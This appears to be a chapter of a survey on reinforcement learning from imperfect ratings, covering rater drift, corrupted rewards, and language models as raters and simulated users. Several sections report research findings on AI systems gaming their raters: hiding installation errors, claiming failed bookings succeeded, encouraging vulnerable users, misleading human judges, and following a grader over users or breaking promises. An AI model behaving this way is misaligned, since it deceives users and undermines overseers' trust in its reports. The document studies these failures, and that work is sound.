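If a rater's standards rise during training, a regression model receives contradictory data. Suppose a run of quality 0.6 gets a rating of 0.6 early on, but an hour later the rater subtracts 0.4 from every rating. A new run of the same quality then gets 0.2, less than a run of quality 0.5 got at the start.

R4's changing rating classes are one response to such shifts. The method merges low classes as the agent improves and adds new ones for runs better than any before. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* links these changes to research on how people adjust their standards over time.

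Changing the classes keeps the scale useful but does not correct old ratings. If equally good runs received three stars in the first hour and two in the second, merging the two classes would remove the contradiction, but also any real difference between two-star and three-star runs. Keeping the classes separate would teach R4 that the earlier runs were better. R4's guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes error-free ratings.

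*Pref-GUIDE* deals with drift by comparing only ratings that the same person gave within a short time. It uses data from 50 people who had rated agents continuously in three video games: bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. People often gave very different ratings to very similar behaviour at different times. *Pref-GUIDE* attributes this to shifting expectations, for example when a rater first rewards exploration and later wants progress towards the goal. The evidence is mainly plots and pairs of similar clips, which do not clearly separate a gradual shift from ordinary inconsistency.

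The method works in three steps:

- It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover about five seconds, and compares every pair, for a total of 45 comparisons.
- If two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, it counts the pair as a tie. Otherwise the clip with the higher rating wins.
- It trains a reward model for each person on these comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model.

In the example above, the rater's scores for runs of quality 0.6 and 0.5 match their quality early on but fall to 0.2 and 0.1 later. The better run gets the higher rating both times because the change in standards affects both ratings equally. A lasting difference in harshness between people also has no effect, since the method compares each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings. However, the method discards the size of the differences, which matters when choosing between gambles. Because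 all the clips have the same length, the comparisons also cannot rule out a constant bonus per step.

Comparisons cannot correct for a careless rater or one with unusual tastes, so a second version of the method adds voting. All 50 reward models vote on each pair of clips, and the average vote becomes the label for training a new model. A narrow majority produces a label near 0.5, which trains the new model to be less certain.

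People guided the agents for five or ten minutes, and the agents then continued training with the learned rewards. With the 15 raters who had scored highest on cognitive tests, the individual version outperformed GUIDE, which predicts the ratings directly, in all three games. With all 50 raters, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Voting gave the best results in both groups, and in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek it outperformed a detailed reward function written by experts.

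Part of this advantage could come from using 50 people's feedback for every agent, but how the method combines that feedback also matters. A single model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons did worse than voting in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, though it did better in bowling. Removing either the short time window or the ties also lowered performance.

Voting cancels errors only if they differ from person to person. If most people overrate fast movement, the majority will overrate it too.

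### What no agent can learn from corrupted ratings

Each of these remedies relies on an assumption about the error, such as that a person's standards stay the same for five seconds. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In its model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function determines which reward the agent observes there. The agent knows neither the true rewards nor the corruption function, and it observes a reward only for the state it is in.

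The theorem applies when no possible true reward function or corruption function can be ruled out. In the worst case, any agent then loses at least half as much true reward as the worst possible policy could lose.

The proof pairs each world with its mirror image. Suppose a place is worth 0.8 and an honest rater gives it 0.8. In the mirror world, the same place is worth 0.2, but the rater reverses the scale and still gives it 0.8. If this holds for every place, the agent sees identical ratings in both worlds and behaves identically, no matter how much data it collects. An agent that earns a true total of 90 over 100 steps in one world therefore earns 10 in the other.

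Since the theorem allows any corruption, Everitt and colleagues also consider a much milder case. At most a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and most states have fairly high rewards. Even so, they construct examples in which an agent that maximises its observed reward ends up with nearly the worst possible result. An agent that knows the ratings may be wrong and tries to maximise the expected true reward does too.

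Suppose there are ten places, any two of which may have false ratings. After visiting all ten, the agent settles on a favourite. It would have seen the same ratings if the favourite were really worth 0.1 and the lowest-rated place were really worth 1. In that case, the agent loses 0.9 per step for as long as it stays with its favourite. This can happen even if the agent doesn't cause or look for errors, though agents that do so create further problems.

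To avoid this result, the agent needs information beyond the rating of its current state, such as a set of safe states whose ratings are known to be correct. Comparing ratings with known values can also expose simple biases in a human rater. If a step known to be worth 0 is rated 0.1, and the rater adds the same bonus everywhere, the experimenter can subtract 0.1 from all ratings. If an outcome known to be worth 0.5 is rated 0.25 and the error is a skew, then ρ must be 2.

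Another source is feedback about states other than the current one, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. For example, a supervisor may occasionally evaluate a described situation carefully, or the agent may infer what is valuable from an expert's actions or from stories. If at most q states corrupt the information the agent receives in them, independent reports from more than 2q states are enough to establish a state's true reward by majority vote. With two corrupt states, reports from five are enough, since at least three will be correct and agree. A single report from a safe state would also be enough. Under these conditions, an agent that can reach every state will learn the true rewards in a finite expected time, and its average loss per step will shrink towards zero.

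This result assumes that errors depend on where the agent receives the information, as with a faulty sensor in one room. If a supervisor wrongly believes that collisions are harmless, the agent will receive the same wrong information in every room, so the majority vote will be wrong too. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human misjudgements probably require different assumptions.

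## When the agent learns to exploit the rater

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using people's judgments of clips from a single camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp from that angle. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions the case as an early example of raters misreading what they saw.

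A friendly or harsh rater makes the same mistakes whatever the agent does, but the hand could produce the misleading view whenever it moved to the right spot. An agent can exploit this kind of error because it is systematic, favours the agent, and is something the agent can learn to trigger.

### How an exploitable error takes over

Trial and error was enough for the hand to learn to fool the raters, without any plan to do so. Suppose an untrained hand grasps the ball in 0.1 per cent of its attempts, hovers in front of it in 2 per cent and visibly misses in the rest. The raters approve of both grasping and hovering. In a simplified version of training, each round doubles the probability of every approved behaviour, then rescales all the probabilities to total 100 per cent.

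| Rounds of training | Real grasps | Hovering | Visible misses | Failures that earn approval (e₋) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2% | 98% | 2% |
| 5 | 2% | 39% | 59% | 40% |
| 10 | 5% | 91% | 4% | 95% |

The agent first hovers by chance. The raters score hovering too highly, so training makes the agent hover more often, which brings it more undeserved approval. Training favours hovering over grasping only because hovering was twenty times as common at the start. After ten rounds, the raters approve of 96 per cent of attempts. Their ratings now hardly differ between attempts, so the agent has little left to learn from, and a real grasp would earn no extra reward.

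The raters' habits never changed, but the share of failures they approved rose from 2 to 95 per cent, and the signal factor J fell from 0.98 to 0.05. J stays the same throughout training if the raters' errors are random, but if the agent can exploit those errors, measuring J before training is little help in predicting its value afterwards.

### Planted triggers

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested exploitable errors by planting them in an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. The flawed checkers accepted every correct answer and every wrong answer with a certain feature, the trigger. In two of the tests, the trigger was a single word. Training used a variant of GRPO with four answers per problem and lasted 500 steps. The table shows how often the models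 then solved new problems on the first attempt.

| Checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the correct result | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

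The two words had such different effects because they led the models to answer in different ways. With "Certainly", the models opened with that word and then did the arithmetic as usual. Their accuracy rose until nearly every answer passed, then stalled. With "python", they wrote program code they could not run and made up a number as its output, so training rewarded them for giving up the step-by-step arithmetic that led to correct answers.

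Even the gain under "Certainly" may be smaller than it looks. The untrained Qwen model already solved 53.3 per cent of the problems when the researchers made its word choice less random, so much of the rise to 64.3 per cent could come from picking already likely words more often.

Egashira and colleagues predict whether a trigger causes a stall or a collapse using a measure they call conditional advantage. They compute each answer's advantage from the true reward, as GRPO would with a perfect checker, and average it over all answers that contain the trigger. Suppose half the answers to every problem are correct, so that a correct answer has an advantage of 1 and a wrong one −1. If 80 per cent of the answers containing a trigger phrase are correct, the phrase then has a conditional advantage of 0.6.

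They measured this for about 60 three-word phrases and did one training run with each phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Trigger | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

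The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" have almost the same conditional advantage, but the first was twice as common and eventually made the model repeat its instructions instead of answering. The second faded as the model came to give mostly correct answers. The true part of the reward already favours phrases that tend to accompany correct answers, so these phrases spread even if they start out rare, and then cause a stall.

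How reliably a trigger earns approval also matters. When "python" earned approval 80 per cent of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell, then began to recover after about 100 steps. When the word earned approval only half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

Gupta and Joshi attribute this last result to a conditional advantage that was too low. But conditional advantage depends only on the true reward, so it doesn't change with how often the checker rewards the trigger. A simpler explanation is that correct arithmetic always gets a reward of 1, so it eventually does better than a trigger that averages 0.5 but can only match one that is always rewarded.

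### Why the error rate predicts so little

Egashira and colleagues also tested narrower versions of the checker that tolerates answers slightly above or below the correct result. They halved the tolerated range by accepting only errors that were too high, or only errors that were too low. Each version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models, especially OLMo, ended up less accurate. This is probably because a one-sided range steers the model towards over- or underestimating.

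A checker that rejected every correct answer written in English penalized the models, so training instead taught them to avoid triggering the error. At first the checker rejected nearly everything, so J was close to zero and the theory of random errors would predict almost no learning. But Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo confused the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic.

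The outcome also depends on the starting model. A third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote the word "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it. But it collapsed with most of the tolerant checkers, possibly because it could already produce nearly correct answers and gained nothing from being rewarded for them.

An error rate measured in advance does not capture how easily the agent can produce the trigger, how reliably the trigger raises the agent's ratings, or whether the triggered behaviour interferes with the task.

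Arithmetic with planted errors is an artificial test, but Gupta and Joshi list similar cases in which nobody planted the error. One language-model judge tended to approve any answer that began like reasoning, and 94 per cent of the outputs from a model trained against it were the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematical problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers. Some unplanted errors do less harm. In one study, unit tests that passed incorrect programs inflated the rewards during training but did not affect accuracy on new problems.

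Occasional accurate ratings can help. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. For errors that had caused a stall, doing this at one step in ten undid most of the damage. For "python", one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took a perfect checker at every second step. The models usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct arithmetic. The flawed checker then gave every answer a passing rating, so the models learned only from the accurate ratings.

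### Simulated users with a weakness

A single word is an easy trigger to study, but raters may also respond to flattery or reassurance. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, played by a language model. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to make the best-rated behaviour more likely and the worst-rated less likely. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to behave safely.

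Within a few rounds it learned harmful behaviour in all four settings:

- When users with personal problems felt drawn to drugs, theft or violence, it encouraged them.
- When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through. They could not see the error message.
- When users asked whether to take a harmful step, such as starting to smoke, it played down the dangers. Simulated users who took the step had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
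- When users brought up politics, it agreed with them, however extreme their views.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward such replies, so the result does not show how often real users would reward them. They therefore repeated the test on personal problems with a population in which only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the vulnerable users and gave everyone else appropriate answers.

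Even a tiny minority of vulnerable users can make harmful encouragement worth learning. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and harmful encouragement raises their ratings by 1 and lowers everyone else's by 1. A chatbot that encourages everyone lowers its average rating by 0.96, while one that can tell the users apart and encourages only the vulnerable ones raises it by 0.02. Because vulnerable users are rare, the chatbot gets fewer chances to learn this, but the best-rated policy is still to encourage only them.

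The chatbot therefore needs a cue to tell which users are vulnerable. In the 2 per cent test, it received notes about each user's history that revealed traits such as gullibility or independence. In further tests, half the users were vulnerable and the cues were less obvious, such as an unrelated trait, a slight difference in the first message or the user's second reply. The chatbot learned to use these too, though in some cases it was less able to tell the users apart.

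One of two safeguards Williams and colleagues tried was mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, harmful behaviour hardly decreased, but the chatbot scored better on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Those tests were already a poor guide, as they often showed no change after harmful training, and none at all when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable.

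The other safeguard was a second language model that vetoed harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried several versions, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently the best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. Instead, the chatbot learned to avoid the bad ratings that came with admitting an error by talking users out of booking, for example by warning someone interested in a foreign film festival that subtitles can be tiring. The second model did not classify this as harmful.

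Some of the learned behaviour may exploit quirks of the language model that played the users, a risk with any simulated user built for training. Williams and colleagues did not test their chatbots on people, partly for ethical reasons. They point out that paid raters are harder to target than users, because the agent usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. It can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

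### Raters who see only part of what happened

One weakness raters share is a limited view of what the agent does. Everyone who watched the robot hand through that camera saw the same false grasp, and none of the simulated users could see the failed booking. Lang and colleagues analyse such cases mathematically. In their model, the rater sees only some of what the agent does, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the average quality of everything the agent might have done, given what the rater saw. They state their results for preferences, but the reasoning is easier to follow with ratings.

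Their main example is an agent that installs software while the rater reads a log. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, failure −4 and not trying 0. The agent can suppress error messages, which lowers the value of a failure to −5 because nobody can then find out what went wrong. A hidden failure leaves the log empty, just as not trying does. The rater believes that an empty log conceals a failure with a probability of 0.2, and so rates it 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1. A log that reports success looks the same whether or not the agent suppresses errors, and the rater gives it a 6.

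| What the agent does | True average | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.5 |
| Does not install | 0 | −1 |

An agent that maximises its ratings will hide errors. It would stop only if the rater suspected a hidden failure behind at least 80 per cent of empty logs. More ratings would not help, because each rating already accurately reflects what the rater believes.

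Lang and colleagues show that this follows a general rule. For any policy,

average rating = true average + average overestimate − average underestimate

If the policy that earns the best ratings is not the truly best policy, it has a higher average rating than the truly best one but a lower true average. The rater's overestimates minus its underestimates must therefore be larger for the top-rated policy, so the rater either overestimates the agent more or underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, and hiding errors is an example.

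The second case can be wasteful. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a suspicious rater takes the empty log to mean that the agent did nothing. The agent can earn a better rating by printing a long report that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification when the agent improves the rater's impression at the expense of true quality.

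The proof assumes unlimited feedback and that the same events always look the same to the rater. It also assumes that the rater's beliefs do not adjust as the agent's policy changes. A perfectly rational rater who knew the agent's exact policy would expect the errors it hides, and the average rating would then match the truth. Real raters rarely know the policy this well, especially while it is still changing.

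Lang and colleagues propose building the rater's beliefs into the reward model. Ordinary training takes the −1 for an empty log as the value of whatever produced it. A learner that knows the rater's beliefs would treat it as an average instead:

0.2 × value of a hidden failure + 0.8 × value of not trying = −1

The true values of −5 and 0 fit this equation, but so do 3 and −2, which would make a hidden failure look better than not trying. Other observations can sometimes rule out the wrong solution. When no observation can, even unlimited ratings leave the true reward ambiguous.

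Lang and colleagues ran four small tests with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three tests. In the fourth, the ratings left the reward ambiguous, which led the agent to keep hiding errors. The reward was also ambiguous in one of the three successful tests, so they attribute that success to luck.

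With human raters, someone would have to find out what each rater believes. Lang and colleagues also prove that small mistakes about these beliefs do little harm if the ratings leave no ambiguity. For complex tasks, they suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features that matter to the raters, because people don't form beliefs about every detail. Another option is to give raters a full view of some episodes, which takes more resources, and a partial view of the others.

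### Are human errors like random noise?

Researchers can largely tolerate human errors that behave like random noise, because these mostly just slow learning as long as J is positive. But if agents can exploit the errors, better optimisation makes the problem worse.

We have good reason to expect rating errors to be close to noise. Many slips and disagreements cancel out across a large group. An agent that doesn't know who will rate it cannot adapt to one person's quirks. In experiments with random flips, such as those by Plesner and colleagues, moderate error rates did little damage.

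But raters also make the same mistakes as one another. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite evidence that people overlook subtle errors and approve of flawed answers that are confident, flattering or long. Random flips leave out these patterns by design. The study by Plesner and colleagues also contains a warning. According to Gupta and Joshi, training stalled when a small language model served as the checker, with a best reward of 0.704 compared with 0.871 for a larger one.

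Wen and colleagues also report figures from students who judged whether computer programs were correct. One student's verdicts correlated at 0.49 with the truth and at 0.63 with another student's. If the students had made their errors independently, their verdicts would have correlated with each other at only about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. They evidently shared many of their mistakes. In a pilot study, most had relied on a few simple tests, which would miss the same faults each time. The figures come from only ten students and one kind of task, but they are hard to reconcile with independent noise.

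An agent can exploit shared errors only if it can also trigger them. A more direct test is to train an agent and see whether people become worse at judging it. Random errors would leave the rate of wrong approvals unchanged.

### Misled evaluators and a failed replication

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, a language model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Simulated raters scored the outputs during training. For the stories, the raters were reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the rating depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests.

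After training, 35 people with experience in reading tasks had three minutes to judge each answer, and the ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training. The table shows how often they approved of wrong outputs, counting only questions and problems that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and simulated rater | Before training | After training |
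|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. People spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Models trained on the true reward misled people far less often.

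*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) questioned whether that study was a fair test of ordinary training.

The article reports that the training program had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 480. For 86 to 88 per cent of the questions, the remaining text did not contain enough information to find the answer. The reward models were not given the story. The model could not learn to answer correctly, and the simulated rater could not judge whether its answers were correct, so only a persuasive argument was left to reward. In the article's own runs with this set-up, the model answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

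The team then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using full stories and a newer language model that could reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the simulated ratings rose too. When the team cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its ratings rose. The missing text therefore accounts for most of the lost accuracy, but the older model or the lack of step-by-step reasoning also contributed to the original result.

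Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the information, since human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. The ICLR Blogposts article objects that those judges had other aids and that the 2024 paper does not mention the restriction.

The replication covers one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with people. Its training produced a more accurate model, but nobody has measured whether that model's remaining errors are easier or harder to spot. In the programming task, the training program also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the team did not rerun that experiment. The original finding that people approved of more wrong outputs from these models still stands, but it is unclear whether ordinary training, in which the model has enough information to find the right answer, would have the same effect.

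The team accepts that training on human feedback can reward an agent for misleading people, and one of its members, Micah Carroll, also co-led the study of simulated users. The disagreement is about when this happens. The planted triggers suggest part of an answer, which is that an agent is most likely to exploit a rater when it can easily reach the trigger but can't easily succeed honestly.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

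In all these experiments, the agent learned to exploit a particular error. Training might also teach a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing it. The grader is the automatic rater that scores a model's outputs in training. A model with this habit could exploit errors it had never encountered. The habit is hard to detect because the model behaves as the developers want as long as the grader rewards what they intend.

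*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) presents a way to tell whether a model is following its grader or its users. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one programming style and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The documents never describe how a model behaves. If each copy then writes programs in the style its grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader rather than the users.

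Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not work as well. The model might not believe it, or might recognise that it is being tested and give the answer it expects the researchers to want.

The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, though it often failed for a model trained to please users. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version to cover three style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests that later versions had not simply become more responsive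 to the documents in general.

The model also took a test of honesty, in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents say the grader rewards | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The difference between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The late version was therefore very honest when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, so an ordinary test under that condition would have made it look more trustworthy than the early version.

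Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that another group had trained on programming tasks until they cheated by altering the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points for the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points for the trained Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned the cheating, so these models seem to have learned something more general than how to alter tests.

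The evidence that the habit grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and the training procedure many times before the method worked reliably, so failing to find the habit in a new model could mean either that the habit was absent or that the documents did not have their intended effect.

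## Language models as raters and simulated users

Most of the simulated raters described so far distort a true reward that the experimenter already has. A language model can rate an agent without one if the experimenter describes the task in words and shows the model what the agent did. Researchers can therefore simulate ratings for tasks whose reward nobody can write down.

However, the experimenter loses control over the errors. A formula's settings determine its errors exactly, but a language model's errors come from its training, and researchers have to discover them. Without a true reward, they can't calculate J, so they have to check the ratings against a benchmark's own test of success or against people's ratings.

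### Rating a robot from images

*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the rater. In three tasks, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, sweep a cube into a hole or push a ball into a goal. For each rating, Gemini received a single image of the table and a short description of the task. The researchers removed the arm from the image to make the objects easier to judge. They first prompted Gemini to analyze the image, then gave it that analysis in a second prompt and asked for a rating, such as bad, average or good.

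The other 20 tasks took place in simulated kitchens, where an agent might have to pick up an egg and cool it in the fridge. One image does not show enough of the task, so Gemini received a series of images and the actions between them, then rated every action. Gemini was prompted to rate an action "average" if it brought the agent closer to the goal, such as by bringing the egg into view. Since each rating covers one image or one action, the reward model doesn't have to divide the rating among many steps.

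The researchers trained the reward model on these ratings using RbRL's class probabilities, but two problems made training unstable. At first nearly every image was bad, so a batch could consist entirely of bad ratings, which left the method no basis for placing the boundaries between classes. The reward model also tended to put everything in the most common class. The researchers solved these problems by including every class in every batch and giving more weight to rare classes.

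The other problem was that Gemini sometimes gave wrong ratings. RbRL's usual loss is −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model assigns to the rating given. The researchers replaced this with the mean absolute error, which here equals 2(1 − P). This multiplies each rating's influence on the reward model by 2P, so a rating with a probability of 50 per cent keeps its full influence, while one with a probability of 1 per cent keeps a fiftieth. Like RIME's filter, this protects against isolated mistakes but not consistent ones.

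Switching to this loss improved results more than balancing the classes did, although its effect on P may not fully explain the improvement. The paper's formula omits the constant k, which is the same as setting k = 1. On a three-class scale, P then never falls below about 15 per cent, so even the least plausible rating keeps almost a third of its influence. Label smoothing did not help, possibly because Gemini's error rate was unknown.

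The researchers measured the agents' success with the benchmarks' own tests. On six of seven kinds of task, the agents did better than agents trained with other rewards from vision-language models. One rival method used Gemini's preferences instead of its ratings, with the same number of queries. It did about as well on the drawer task but learned almost nothing on the kitchen tasks, with only about 75 preferences for each. For picking up and placing objects, agents trained on Gemini's ratings even did better than those trained on the benchmark's own reward, which is given only for success. Each result is an average of three runs, and the kitchen agents started with three human demonstrations per task.

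Agents did worse with four rating classes than with the best smaller number. That number was two for the cube, which is either in the hole or not, and three for the drawer, which can be half open. A formula can apply a ten-point scale consistently, but Gemini's ratings probably became less consistent with as few as four levels.

The method also worked on a real robot arm. Gemini rated recordings of people operating the arm, and an agent then learned from the recordings and the ratings. It opened a drawer in 60 per cent of attempts, compared with 37 per cent for an agent rewarded only at the end of each recording and 23 per cent for one that simply imitated the recordings.

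### Conversations with a simulated user

In a conversation, a language model can play the user as well as rate the assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, gave each simulated user a goal that the assistant could not see, such as making a text more concise. The user and assistant each sent up to five messages, a limit that covers 91 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Two other language models, which knew the user's goal, then scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10. The assistant was trained with GRPO, using the average of the two scores as its reward.

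The simulated user is part of the training environment because its replies determine what the assistant has to respond to next. Unrealistic replies can therefore skew the assistant's training even if all the ratings are correct. For example, if simulated users always explain clearly what they want, the assistant never practises with people who don't.

### One rating per turn or one per conversation

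Rating every turn, instead of scoring each conversation once, makes credit assignment easier. The effect depends on how researchers combine the ratings, for example when a user makes a vague request and the assistant can either guess what they want or ask.

| First reply | Rating of turn 1 | Rating of turn 2 | Rating of turn 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Question | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

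The assistant learns to guess if each reply is credited only with its own rating. Rewarding the whole conversation with the average rating teaches it to ask a question instead, but gives all three replies the same credit. A compromise is to credit each reply with the average of its own rating and all later ratings. The question then gets 4.0 and the guess 3.3, and a poor third reply would no longer benefit from two good ones before it.

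Adding up the ratings would bring back the problem of the robot that drives in circles. Two turns rated 5 add up to 10, while five turns rated 3 add up to 15, so the assistant would gain by dragging out the conversation. Averaging removes this incentive but can create the opposite one. After two turns rated 5, a useful third turn rated 4 lowers the average, so the assistant gains if the user leaves early.

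Ratings for each turn can also reduce noise. If the errors are independent, averaging five ratings reduces the typical error to 45 per cent of that of a single rating. Averaging does not remove a constant bias.

According to *MIMESIS*, the UserRL framework (2025) examined how to assign rewards to turns, how to score whole conversations and how the choice of simulated user affects training. *MIMESIS* adopts UserRL's version of GRPO, which can give each of the agent's turns its own advantage. Suh and colleagues used one score per conversation. Comparing their results with those of *MIMESIS* cannot show which approach is better, because the two studies also used different simulated users, raters and assistants.

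### An assistant trained on its average rating

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, published in October 2026, presents a simulated user that also rates the assistant's replies. Before writing each message, it produces a private evaluation that includes a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a note on whether the assistant followed the instructions. The researchers trained it on about 130,000 WildChat conversations. The real users had left no such evaluations, so the simulator learned to imitate ones that Gemini 3.1 Pro had inferred from the conversations.

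The researchers averaged the simulator's ratings over each of the 909 conversations and calculated the correlation between these averages and the single rating each real user gave. For the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.24 before training, when the model was only prompted to act as the user, and 0.38 after. For the largest, with 27 billion, it was 0.34 before and 0.38 after, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a correlation of 0.38 is modest, since the simulated ratings then account for only about 15 per cent of the variation in how users ranked the conversations.

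They then trained a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to maximise its average rating across turns. The ratings came either from the simulated user, a model with 4 billion parameters, or from a larger outside judge. They tested the assistant on WildBench, which has 1,024 tasks from real conversations, each with a checklist of requirements.

| Simulated user | Source of the ratings | Requirements met |
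|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Outside judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Simulated user | 40.5% |
| Trained on users' messages | Outside judge | 40.6% |
| Trained on messages and evaluations | Outside judge | 41.1% |
| Trained on messages and evaluations | Simulated user | 41.4% |

Every version of the training added at least 11 points, and the choice of simulator and rater changed the result by at most 1.6 points. When the researchers resampled a single trained assistant's answers, its scores varied by up to about a point, which does not include differences between training runs. The simulated user's own ratings were therefore about as useful as the judge's, but it is uncertain whether they were better. Using them reduced the computation for training by more than half.

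Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the final test, which may have favoured the simulator trained on its evaluations. If Gemini rates a certain style highly, the simulator could learn to reward that style and the assistant could learn to produce it. Gemini would then rate the change as an improvement. The researchers did not test the assistants with people.

### Users who are too helpful

Developers train language models to be helpful, and the models still behave this way when prompted to play a user. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this assistant bias. Simulated users cooperate, explain themselves clearly and persist until they reach their goal, while real users get confused, lose trust and leave.

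To study the bias, Jeong and colleagues had the model Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same conversations from the user's point of view and from the assistant's. They compared the activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) and used the average difference between the two points of view as the direction that represents the user's role. Adding this direction to the activations while the model writes, a technique called steering, makes its messages shorter and more casual.

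The table compares real students in maths tutoring sessions with the same model playing a confused student. It shows the share of messages that another language model labelled as showing each kind of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Real students | Simulated students | Simulated, strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for clarification | 37% | 75% | 73% |
| Misunderstanding something | 22% | 4% | 19% |
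| Expressing doubt | 34% | 39% | 57% |
| Making a mistake | 10% | 13% | 25% |

Without steering, the simulated students asked for clarification twice as often as real ones but rarely misunderstood anything. A tutor trained with them would get little practice at noticing misunderstandings that students don't mention. Steering corrected this fault but exaggerated the students' doubts and mistakes. It also made the model less faithful to descriptions of individual students.

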